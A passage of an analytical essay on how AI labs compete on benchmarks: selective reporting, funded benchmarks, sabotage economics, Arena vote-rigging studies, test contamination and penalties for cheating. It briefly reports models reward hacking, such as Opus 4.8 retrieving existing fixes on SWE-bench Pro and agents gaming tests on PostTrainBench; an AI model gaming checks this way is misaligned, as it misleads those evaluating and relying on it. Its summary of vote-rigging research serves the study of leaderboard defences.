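If half the labs ran the test, the cutoff t is about 41, so labs that ran it hide the worst 41% of scores. If 90% ran it, they hide scores below 24, and if 99% did, they hide scores below 9. Unravelling is complete, with labs reporting every score, only when everyone knows that every lab has a result.

There are hundreds of AI benchmarks, no lab is expected to report them all, and a test run inside a lab leaves no public trace. Readers of a launch post with 40 results can't tell how many others the lab obtained. Labs also rarely publish how many configurations they tried, so readers usually can't judge how much to discount the best result for luck.

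Even a visible gap is hard to interpret. OpenAI's launch post has 40 rows of results, and 23 of them have no score for Fable 5.1. Astra is ahead on 15 of the other 17. The empty cells aren't necessarily defeats that OpenAI hid. The ARC-AGI-3 cell is empty because no result for Fable 5.1 existed when the post came out, and on three biology and chemistry tests OpenAI explains that the Fable models refuse most of the questions. Most of the other gaps are unexplained, but a model only days old is bound to lack some results. The post also has no score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a test OpenAI could have run at any time.

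Unravelling should work better for results that readers expect to see. If every lab has reported a benchmark for two years, readers are likely to ask why one lab left it out. This may be one reason labs publish some losses. OpenAI's post includes Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, the lowest of the four scores in the row, and Astra's fourth place on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis publishes its index anyway, so OpenAI had less to gain by leaving that ranking out.

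The expected set of tests changes quickly, however. Meta's methodology for the first Muse Spark covers 20 benchmarks. Only three of them, in newer or older versions, are on the developer page for Muse Spark 1.3 five months later. Most of the dropped benchmarks test knowledge or image understanding, and the new page is for programmers who want agents, so the change of audience probably explains much of the difference. Readers still cannot follow one model family from release to release.

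### Benchmarks that labs pay for or build

A lab can also influence a test before anyone takes it. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI presented as protected against gaming. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to the problems. The published version of Emrani's talk corrects a claim that OpenAI could see the entire dataset. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was to receive the problem statements but not the solutions for a reserved portion.

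OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to Emrani, and its employees described the benchmark as strongly held out. When OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, no independent party had verified the score. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

Access can help even a lab that keeps such a promise. It can use the problems and solutions to score its models privately, compare training methods by their results, and choose when to announce a score. Even if it has only the problem statements, it can see which areas of mathematics to prepare for and could pay experts to solve them. So even the reserved portion was not fully held out from OpenAI.

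If access to FrontierMath had given OpenAI a large and lasting advantage, its models should have kept doing unusually well on the benchmark. The o3 score was surprisingly high for its time, but OpenAI had no lead just before Astra. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on Tier 4, the hardest set, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 87.8%. Astra then reached 97.6%. The earlier lack of a lead is indirect evidence against such an advantage, because Sol might have scored even lower without the access. A better check would compare how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and on problems whose solutions were withheld, using another lab's model as a control.

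Labs also report results on private tests they built. OpenAI describes nine of the 40 results in its GPT-6 post as internal, on subjects such as design work, database migration and hallucination. Astra comes first on all nine, but five of them either compare it only with OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol or are just a second setting of the same comparison. Astra leads on 17 of the 23 other tests that include a rival's score. At that rate, it would lead on all four internal tests that include rivals about 30% of the time by chance, so its perfect record is not in itself a sign of bias. However, outsiders can't rerun the internal tests to check for bias.

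Labs don't always win on the tests they build. Meta published results from its internal index of how well agents follow instructions, and they put Muse Spark 1.3 behind both Sol and Opus 5. A lab's advantage on its own test may disappear altogether when it releases the tasks for others to use. GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI wrote, and in September Fable 5.1 led it with 1,853 points to Sol's 1,711. In Meta's April tests on the hardest part of HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, Meta's first Muse Spark scored 42.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 40.1%.

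## Sabotage: what the models predict and what has been seen

Leaving a strong rival out of a launch table doesn't change the rival's score elsewhere. A lab that wants a higher rank could also try to lower that score, or to hold back the rival's next model. Economists call this sabotage, which means spending effort or money to lower a rival's result without raising one's own. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) gives the example of John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s. Some of his salesmen didn't have to sell anything. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling their orders.

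When the prize goes to whoever has the higher score, a lab has a reason to sabotage a rival, because the rival's loss of five points helps the lab as much as gaining five points itself. Payment by absolute score gives it no such reason. If customers paid $2 million for every point a lab's model scored, taking five points off a rival's model would earn the lab nothing. It also wouldn't help the lab earn a bonus for reaching 90%.

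### Adding sabotage to the two-lab contest

Suppose each lab can pay to take points off the other's score. If B takes off s_B points, A's score is

score of A = μ_A − s_B + ε_A

A wins when its effort plus its sabotage, μ_A + s_A, exceeds B's total by more than B's advantage in luck. One more point of either kind therefore raises A's chance of winning by the same amount. When the labs are level, each of them chooses effort and sabotage so that

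C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0)

K′(s) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0)

Here K is the cost of sabotage, including the risk of getting caught. With a $100 million prize gap and 10 points of noise, a point is worth $2.8 million, as before. If the marginal cost of sabotage is $1 million times s, each lab takes 2.8 points off the other at a cost of about $4 million, and their order stays the same. Doubling the prize gap doubles sabotage to 5.6 points and quadruples each lab's cost to about $16 million.

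In this version each lab still puts in 14 points of productive effort, because each point of effort adds a point to its score. Effort falls if sabotage instead destroys a share of a rival's points. If each lab expects to lose 20% of its points, one more point of effort adds only 0.8 to its score. Each lab then puts in 11.3 points of effort, of which 9.0 count toward its score. Effort also falls if sabotage uses the same staff or computing power as real work.

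With three or more labs, a saboteur has to choose a victim. Suppose lab A expects to score 10 points more than labs B and C, each score has a standard deviation of 10, and only first place wins a prize. Taking a point off A's score raises B's chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points, while taking a point off C's raises it by about 0.6. A is the better target because B has to beat the best of the others, which is usually A. But Chowdhury and Gürtler note that if everyone except the last contestant wins a prize, contestants would rather sabotage weak rivals.

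Strong contestants may respond by staying out of the contest, or by holding back early to avoid becoming a target. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite experiments with three-person contests in which whoever led before the final round suffered the most sabotage, and contestants worked less early on because they expected this.

The economist Kai Konrad showed in 2000 that sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows. A lab that improves its own model gains on every rival, while a lab that lowers one rival's score gains only on that rival, and the other labs benefit too without any effort. Among N equally strong labs with a prize only for first place, taking a point off one rival's score is worth 1/(N − 1) as much as adding a point to one's own.

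| Number of labs | Value of adding a point to one's own score | Value of taking a point off one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 5 | $2.3 million | $0.6 million |
| 10 | $1.5 million | $0.2 million |

If prizes instead decline smoothly over ten places, as rewards from customers probably do, lowering the score of one of nine rivals by a point is worth only about $50,000.

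Konrad's argument doesn't apply to an act that harms every rival at once. It also matters less when most contestants have no chance of winning. If eight of ten labs are far behind, the other two are in much the same position as in a two-lab contest.

### Experiments, sport and online contests

People hide sabotage, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories and sport. An earlier review, also called *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), describes a 2005 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch. Groups of four competed for a prize and could pay to reduce one another's output. In some groups, another participant played the employer and set the prizes. Both productive effort and sabotage rose with the winner's prize. In a 2011 experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch let the employer and the contestants communicate. They often agreed on smaller prize differences in return for high output, and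 sabotage fell. It also fell when the instructions called it "sabotage", so moral scruples evidently matter too.

An experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) is closer to a leaderboard decided by votes. Participants did a clerical task and then privately assessed the quantity and quality of one another's work. They under-reported their rivals' performance, which cost them nothing, and those who expected their rivals to do the same worked less. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid a fixed wage, so winning earned no extra money. People still worked harder when they were told their rank. When they could also pay to damage others' results, some did, and effort was lower than with the ranking alone. A lab whose staff enjoy being first for its own sake could also be tempted to sabotage its rivals.

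In judo, athletes can break up an opponent's attack in ways that the rules penalise. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) compared 1,422 world championship fights from before and after a 2009 rule change that let each athlete do this once without penalty. Athletes did it considerably more often after the change, with lower-ranked athletes doing it more than others and higher-ranked opponents facing it more. But a judo fight has only two contestants, so the study can't show whether sabotage declines as the number of contestants grows.

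In *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019) studied much larger contests on Threadless, a website that ran weekly T-shirt design competitions. Visitors rated the designs from zero to five stars, and the company picked winners from the highest-rated. Designers could rate their rivals' entries and their own. The data cover 511 contests, about 75,000 people and 38 million ratings. To isolate strategic ratings, Riedl and colleagues compared each person's ratings in weeks when they had entered a design with their ratings in weeks when they had not, and competitors' ratings of a design with outsiders' ratings of the same design.

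Riedl and colleagues found no sabotage on average. Designers were slightly less likely to give other entries zero stars when they were competing. But the best designers became up to 4.5 percentage points more likely to give one another zero stars. When the site raised the prize from $500 to $1,000, competitors' use of zero stars rose by 2.2 points relative to non-competitors'. The researchers read this as sabotage in response to the larger prize. However, competitors had started 3.7 points below non-competitors, so they still gave fewer zeros after the change, and the larger prize may just have made them less generous.

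Self-promotion was much more common. Three quarters of designers rated their own entry, and 97% of those ratings were five stars, although other people's ratings averaged 1.8. If the site had ignored every rating by a competitor, the winner would have changed in 12% of contests. That is an upper limit on the effect of strategic ratings, because many of those ratings were probably honest.

Competitors gave zero stars more often in larger contests, contrary to Konrad's prediction. A likely reason is that a rating takes one click, so a designer can mark down hundreds of rivals almost as easily as one.

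### What would count as sabotage among AI labs

Releasing a better model or cutting prices also hurts rivals, but a lab does these things to offer customers something they want. Fair criticism can lower a rival's standing too. The audit of Arena led by Cohere, a competitor of Meta, gave readers accurate information about private testing, so it was useful whatever Cohere's motives were. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about politics, where exposing an opponent's lies helps voters and discourages lying. Security measures also have a purpose other than hurting rivals. A lab may sell a model only to vetted customers because others could misuse it.

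When it is unclear whether an act is sabotage, it helps to ask whether the lab would have done it if the rival's rank could not change. A lab would clearly not secretly vote against a rival's model in that case.

### Vote rigging on Arena

Models on Arena are anonymous, so anyone who wants to vote against one must first identify its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could do this with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes.

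In the simulation, 557 dishonest votes pushed the first-ranked model down to second, and 696 lifted the second-ranked model to first. Pushing the third-ranked model down one place took 3,125 votes; it already had by far the most votes of the top five. A given model appears in few comparisons, so casting the 557 votes meant going through about 35,000 comparisons. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to waste fewer of them. Each rating depends on all the others, so votes between two other models can also change the target model's rating. With these votes included, a few hundred were enough to improve a model's rank. So few votes can matter because the leading models have very similar ratings.

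In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They could raise 23 of the models by more than ten places by adding up to 10,000 votes. For many models, fewer than 2,000 votes were enough for a rise of two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, which would mean up to about 185,000 votes on Arena's main text board today. That extrapolation is very rough. The 557 votes in the earlier simulation were only about 0.03% of the total, so the number needed must also depend heavily on how close the models are and how many votes each already has.

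A lab could also hurt a rival without voting, by entering extra models that usually beat the rival's model but lose to the lab's own. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, adding ten copies of the most helpful model lifted some models by up to 15 places, though most gained between one and seven. The presence of a whole family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, also shifted others by up to four places, so a model may drop after a competitor's launch without anyone intending it.

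A lab willing to rig votes would probably do better to vote for its own model than against a rival's. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can recognise its own model's answers far more easily than a rival's, for instance by checking them against its records. Voting for its own model also helps it against every rival, while voting against one rival helps all the other labs as well. By the definitions used here, secretly voting for one's own model would be cheating but not sabotage.

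Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its staff on defences. The site already had bot detection and limits on how much each visitor could do, and was adding logins and tests to tell humans from software. The researchers estimated that preparing an attack would cost about $440 with no defences. Logins and limits force an attacker to obtain many accounts and pay for each action.

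Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can escape that check by following the public ranking on every comparison that doesn't involve the target. Publishing slightly altered ratings could catch such an attacker but would make the leaderboard less accurate. Huang and colleagues conclude that defences can make an attack much more expensive but can hardly stop someone who hires enough people. Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest gain from added entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly.

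None of these studies identifies a lab that has rigged votes, and Arena's developers said in the January 2025 study that they knew of no attempts. Proof of rigging would not necessarily implicate a lab, because people who bet on Arena's rankings also have a motive. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, published by Castle, describes a suspicious case from June 2026, when a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart and a betting site paid out on it. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has proved that a bettor was responsible, and there is no evidence against the singer. Castle, which sells protection against bots and so has an interest in the threat, reports no proven case on Arena. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged Arena's votes to win bets, but Arena's operators suggested that their filters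 may have removed the votes.

### Contract terms, access and test settings

A company can use its contracts to stop customers from publishing unwelcome comparisons. The database company Oracle did this in the 1980s after the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in which its software performed badly. Such a term mainly protects the company's own reputation, although it could also keep a better rival from showing its lead. Whatever AI labs' contracts say, the leading labs publish comparisons with one another's models, as in their launch tables of September 2026.

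Cutting off a rival's access is closer to sabotage, because a lab that loses a good programming assistant may work more slowly. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic lost a paying customer, and OpenAI may have lost a useful tool. But a company has an ordinary commercial reason not to help a competitor copy its product. Anthropic also said that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety tests, which a lab that mainly wanted to spoil comparisons would probably not have offered.

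A lab that tests a rival's model can choose settings that lower its score. The September tables are poor evidence that labs do this. Some rivals' scores for Claude models were lower than Anthropic's, but differences in graders and settings could explain much of the gap. On AutomationBench, Meta reported a much higher score for Opus 5 than Anthropic did, the opposite of what sabotage would produce.

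Neglect is more likely than sabotage, because it saves money and needs no ill will. Proving sabotage would require evidence that the lab knew of better settings and chose not to use them. Independent testers could at least measure the damage by running both models under each lab's recommended settings.

### Why there is so little evidence

Sabotage among AI labs may be rare. Labs have many ways to raise their own scores, most of them legal, and a higher score helps against every rival. The Threadless designers had both options, and they promoted themselves far more than they attacked others. Fear of retaliation may also restrain labs. In the experiments Chowdhury and Gürtler review, people struck back when they knew who had harmed them, and this threat discouraged sabotage. A lab that cuts off a rival or publishes an unfairly low score for its model does so openly, and may want the rival's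 cooperation later.

Secrecy could explain the lack of evidence for vote rigging better than it explains the lack of evidence for the other methods. A lab knows when it has lost access to a competitor's model and can rerun a test on which a competitor gave it a poor score, and it would have good reason to complain about either. Votes on Arena are anonymous to the public, and the simulations suggest that a few hundred votes spread over many accounts could be enough to change a close ranking. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that vote rigging is rare.

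Having many rivals probably discourages sabotage that takes substantial resources, since most of the benefit would go to other labs. This protection is weaker at the very top, where only two or three labs may have a real chance of coming first, and on smaller leaderboards with few serious contenders. It also does little to prevent sabotage that takes only a click. The most likely reason nobody has caught a lab sabotaging another seems to be that labs gain more from raising their own scores. Undetected sabotage is a serious possibility only for votes. Arena could test for it with its own records, for example by checking whether votes against a leading model jump just before a rival's launch or a betting deadline.

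## Which labs game more, and whether rank is the reason

If competition for rank drives gaming, it should also predict which labs game most. Labs that are behind have less to lose, but in theory, whether they game more than the leaders depends on how often anyone checks. *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank-Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) models two contestants who know which of them is ahead and who each decide whether to cheat, at the risk of an audit. The leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are unlikely, and the trailing contestant has more when audits are likely.

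Suppose lab A is 10 points ahead of lab B, each score has 10 points of noise, and cheating adds 10 points. If both are honest, A wins 76% of the time. With no audits, B cheats, which cuts A's chance to 50%. A can restore it to 76% by cheating too, a gain of 26 percentage points. Against a leader that cheats, B gains only 16 percentage points by cheating, from 8% to 24%. Both labs cheat in this example, but A has the stronger incentive because B's cheating would otherwise erase its lead.

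Now suppose each lab faces a 30% chance of an audit, and a lab caught cheating forfeits the prize to an honest rival. B still gains by cheating, winning 35% of the time instead of 24%. But A does better by staying honest. It then wins 65% of the time, partly because B is sometimes disqualified, compared with 58% if it cheats too.

AI benchmarks are much closer to the case without audits. Most labs keep their training data secret, and a lot of gaming breaks no rule that could disqualify a lab. Outsiders can examine open-weight models more easily, but the labs that release them mostly trail the leaders, so this scrutiny should further discourage trailing labs from gaming. If rank is the reason for gaming, then, the leading labs should inflate their scores at least as much as the labs chasing them. If the chasing labs inflated theirs clearly more, that would be evidence against Stowe and Gilpatric's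 model as an account of AI labs.

### Scores on public and unseen questions

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, new school mathematics problems written to match it. Several model families scored lower on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another comparison from 2024, in which researchers wrote a new test to match a public question-answering test and ran 20 models on both. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the public test.

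Governments now make such comparisons too. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and four other models on two benchmarks. The first was SWE-bench Verified, from which CAISI used 489 of the public tasks. The second was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. CAISI gives no task count for PortBench.

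| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (not public) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |

The two Chinese models have the largest differences, but these don't measure inflation, because rewriting a tool is a different job from fixing a bug and some models may just be worse at it. Using another lab's model as a control is of limited help, because the result depends on which model is used. GLM-5.2 drops 31 points more than GPT-5.5 but only 7 points more than Opus 4.8, and chance could explain the smaller gap, which has a standard error of about 6.5. Even Anthropic's two models are 17 points apart.

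A study by Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, found a similar contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed. When Cursor hid the projects' history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points, while GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's scores fell by one point each, according to a summary by the software company Hyrax (2026). This doesn't show that Anthropic wanted its model to look up answers. Still, both labs were competing for places near the top, so a difference this large probably comes from how they trained their models rather than how much they valued a high rank.

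CAISI compared DeepSeek's reported results for DeepSeek V4 with its own. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was level with American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. That six-month difference is large for this field, but some of it must come from DeepSeek's choice of which benchmarks to report. CAISI is also a US government body judging a Chinese company, and outsiders can't rerun its unpublished tests.

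Some comparisons find no inflation. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 published questions and 112 held-out ones. Across 28 models, scores averaged 3.8 points lower on the published questions than on the held-out ones, and only seven models did better on the published set. *AusClinBench* warns that this comparison is not a test of contamination. The tournament account predicts no gaming here, because no lab gains much from ranking first on a new and specialised medical test, but nearly every other account predicts the same, so the result is only weak evidence for it.

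In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, the overfitting happens while the model is working. The model can check its work against some test cases, and the benchmark then scores it on hidden ones. Over 21 tasks, 13 of 14 models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. The other, Argon, scored 35 points higher and ranked fourth on the visible cases. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on both sets, with a typical gap of 14.5 points. These gaps are only weak evidence of how any lab prepared its model.

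### Models that recite the test

Researchers can search open-weight models for the test questions themselves. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined four Chinese base models, which have been through the main stage of training but not the later stage that turns models into assistants. The team gave each model some solved examples and one benchmark question, then made it keep writing after it answered. If the model produced another question from the same test, word for word and with the official answer, the team counted that question as leaked.

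The team then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | GSM8K problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
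| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's ERNIE falls from first place to last under this adjustment. But the adjustment greatly overstates inflation, because a model might have solved a leaked question anyway. On GSM8K, the figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. If the others are a fair guide to its ability, the leak added roughly 5 points to its GSM8K score, while the adjustment removes 74. The actual gain could be well above 5 points, since the model may also have trained on questions it did not recite.

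Qin and colleagues also ran two newer models on 89 tasks from DeepSWE and on versions of the same tasks that other researchers had altered. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* had described DeepSWE's problems as unlikely to be in models' training data. The altered tasks may just be harder, and the comparison included no American model, so it can't show whether the Chinese models depend more on familiar tasks than American ones do.

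On balance, leading labs don't seem to inflate their scores more than the labs behind them, which counts against the prediction. GSM1k and the CAISI figures suggest that trailing labs inflate more, with Opus 4.8 as the main exception. One possible reason is that labs short of computing power find test preparation easier than real improvement, and so game more whatever their rank. The example with audits leaves this out by assuming that cheating adds the same 10 points for everyone. Rank can't be the only reason in any case, because none of the four base models comes from a top lab, yet the amount they recite ranges from very little to nearly an entire benchmark.

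### The suspicion about GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2's lab could be accused of gaming PostTrainBench, where the model ranks first. On that benchmark, an AI agent trains a base model to score well on a set of tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* puts GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 there, but third on FrontierSWE, fifth on the index of the testing company Vals, and between the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on LiveBench. If a lab had prepared for one test, we would expect its model to do best on that test and worse on most others, as GLM-5.2 does.

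A model compared on enough benchmarks will do unusually well on one of them by luck or because of a real strength. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable and GPT-5.5 struggle on PostTrainBench and doesn't know why, so a model's surprisingly high rank there may be due to its rivals' weak results. The benchmark also penalises agents that game the tests they are given, so rank depends partly on which agents cheat and whether the graders notice. According to *To Train or To Game*, on the blog thinkingaides, Opus 4.6 had the best average in the original study, 23.2%, but was penalised for gaming repeatedly.

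The newsletter Interconnects defends Z.ai more broadly. Its post *GLM-5.3*, about the next model in the series, grants that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, and that the model is probably narrower than theirs. But it calls the scores "the real deal" and credits Z.ai's skill at the later stages of training, the skill PostTrainBench measures. AI researchers were still choosing GLM-5.2 for their own work weeks after its release. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, which makes false reporting unlikely, although that check would not detect training on similar questions.

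None of this evidence shows that Z.ai prepared GLM-5.2 for PostTrainBench. Running the model on the same task with new target tests would be a fair check.

### Catching up with the leader

Labs pay attention to where they are behind. Raman and colleagues found in Arena's data that labs tend to improve most where they trail, a pattern that holds for 10 of the 12 labs. They estimate that labs gain 4.8 extra points for every 10 points of gap, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th model shrank by 53%, its margin over the 20th by 61%, and its margin over the 50th by 66%. This could partly reflect a few labs releasing many similar models, but the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

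A lab that trails in coding could catch up by buying better programming data or by teaching its model to lay out code the way Arena's voters like. Interconnects describes a practice somewhere between the two, in which many companies "buy data on the benchmarks they're behind on". How much of the gain is real depends on how much that data helps with other tasks.

Some of the catching up must be real, because it also appears on government tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a leading American model from December 2025, and about as good at cybersecurity as one from February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models had narrowed the gap in cybersecurity during the year, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. Release dates also make followers look closer than they are. Interconnects argues that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models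 back for months while Z.ai probably takes days, so public leaderboards compare a follower's newest work with a leader's older work.

Raman and colleagues examined whether labs respond to their own weaknesses or to their rivals' strengths. A lab can be 20 points behind in mathematics because its own model is weak there or because a rival has just improved sharply. If the lab cares about rank, it should respond similarly in both cases. In their data, labs mostly seem to catch up where their own models are weak, and the strength of the best rival matters less. Weaker models also catch up more than strong ones. This looks more like labs fixing obvious faults, or making the easiest improvements, than chasing a competitor.

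I would not lean on this too heavily, were it not that

 so little other evidence separates the two motives. The main estimate compares labs within the same category and quarter, when nearly all of them face the same leader. If they all worked harder because that leader had pulled ahead, the comparison would hide it.

Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards cause any of this. Labs react to one another while the whole field improves, and there are no similar labs without a leaderboard to compare them with. Even if Arena closed, a lab whose model was bad at mathematics would have reason to improve it for its customers.

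### If rank were not the reason

Labs might be aiming for a fixed score, which can motivate them as much as a rival does. If large customers insisted on 90%, scores would bunch just above 90%. With 200 models spread evenly between 80% and 100%, about ten should fall in each one-point band, so finding three in the band just below 90% and 17 in the band just above would be a strong hint that labs were aiming for that score. Labs would also lose interest in a benchmark once they had passed the mark, and a rival's launch wouldn't change their plans. No published study seems to have looked for such bunching. The September launch tables include columns of rivals' scores, which is some evidence against this explanation.

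The "state of the art" moves whenever somebody beats it, though people often describe it as a fixed target. A lab that wants it therefore wants first place. Such a lab would differ from others competing on rank if it didn't care about the lower places, and so worked no harder to rise from eighth to third than to stay eighth.

If contamination is accidental, it should depend on how old a test is and how widely people have copied it, and should be just as common on tests that a lab never reports. Labs that collect much the same public web pages should also end up with similar amounts, but 96% of HumanEval leaked in Baidu's base model and 9% in DeepSeek's. Differences in filtering could explain the gap, or a single carelessly included file, as happened with Soofi S. The leaked tests don't look chosen for prestige either. Baidu's model reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, an easy science test from 2018,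 but almost nothing from the newer and harder MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is less likely to have learned hidden test rules from an old web crawl. Qin and colleagues found that on 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, it stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When they asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. An automatic judge did the counting, with one attempt per task. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the rules probably came from that later training, for which labs choose or buy their data. Moonshot could still have bought the material without knowing what was in it.

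Pressure inside a lab could also produce gaming. Teams may compete for computing power or promotion, and managers may offer bonuses for reaching a score. If that were the whole explanation, teams would inflate results even on internal tests that no outsider sees, and they would do so before staff reviews rather than before rivals' launches. Two teams in one lab might differ as much as two labs. The 17-point difference between Anthropic's models in CAISI's tests fits this explanation, but it also fits many others, since Mythos Preview is a much stronger model. Little is public about how labs set bonuses. LeCun's account of Llama 4 suggests that a team can lose its standing with the chief executive after a disappointing result. But a chief executive who is upset about a leaderboard presumably cares about rank, in which case the pressure on staff still comes from competition between labs.

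Advertising is the hardest motive to separate from rank, because labs usually advertise their scores by comparing them with rivals' scores. If all that mattered were a big number on launch day, labs would concentrate on famous benchmarks, a lab in eighth place would have as much reason to inflate its score as one in second, and scores would work as well in advertising without any rivals beside them. Franzen's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro covers both its likely place as the top open-weight model and allegations about paid influencers. Even if the allegations are true, paid promotion and the pursuit of rank would have served the same campaign. According to Interconnects, Z.ai benefits from the story of an underdog matching American giants, which depends on a ranking. Interconnects also says that Z.ai's scores on the Artificial Analysis index and similar lists have a very direct effect on its share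 price, but gives no figures for the effect.

Replacing one benchmark with another in a widely followed index would help to separate these explanations. Much of the reward for rank would move to the new test immediately, while the old one would remain as famous and as common on the web as before. If labs game for rank, their next models should show less inflation on the old test and more on the new one. Inflation on the old test would stay the same if it came from accidental contamination or a customer's fixed requirement for a score on that test. Inflation driven by advertising would follow whichever test buyers still recognised, probably with a delay. To check, researchers would need equivalents of both benchmarks, written before the change and unseen by the labs, and enough models from each lab released before and after it.

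## Rules that weaken the incentive

The obvious remedy is to punish cheats, and the two-lab contest gives an idea of how harsh the punishment would have to be. Suppose both labs are equally good and honest, and lab A considers cheating in a way that would add k points to its score. Its chance of winning would rise from one half to G(k), the probability that B's advantage in luck is smaller than k points. Cheating is then worth

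gain = ΔW · [G(k) − ½]

If first place is worth $100 million more than second and each score has 10 points of noise, cheating that adds 10 points raises lab A's chance of winning from 50% to 76%, a gain of about $26 million. If A has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed about $260 million to deter it.

With 50 points of noise, the same cheating gains only $5.6 million, and a penalty of $56 million is enough to deter it. With 5 points of noise, it gains $42 million, so a more precise leaderboard needs harsher penalties. Adding noise on purpose would be a poor solution, because at 50 points of noise each lab's honest effort in the Lazear and Rosen example falls from 14 points to under 3.

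A leaderboard can remove a lab's model and exclude the lab for a while, but it can't fine the lab $260 million. If a lab caught cheating also loses the prize, the extra penalty needed to deter cheating falls to about $184 million. In the Lazear and Rosen example, taking part in a contest is worth about $30 million to each lab after the cost of its effort, so a lab would have to miss about six later contests to lose that much.

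### Passing the prize on

What happens to a cheat's prize also affects the incentive to cheat. Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, point out that the return to cheating depends on whether others cheat, so the same rules can lead to more than one stable outcome. They find that giving the prize to the best contestant who did not cheat reduces both this problem and the monitoring needed.

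In the two-lab example, suppose each lab faces a 40% chance of an audit that always detects cheating, and the only penalty is loss of the prize. The table gives A's expected prize money.

| What B does | A stays honest | A cheats |
|---|---|---|
| B stays honest | $50.0 million | $45.6 million |
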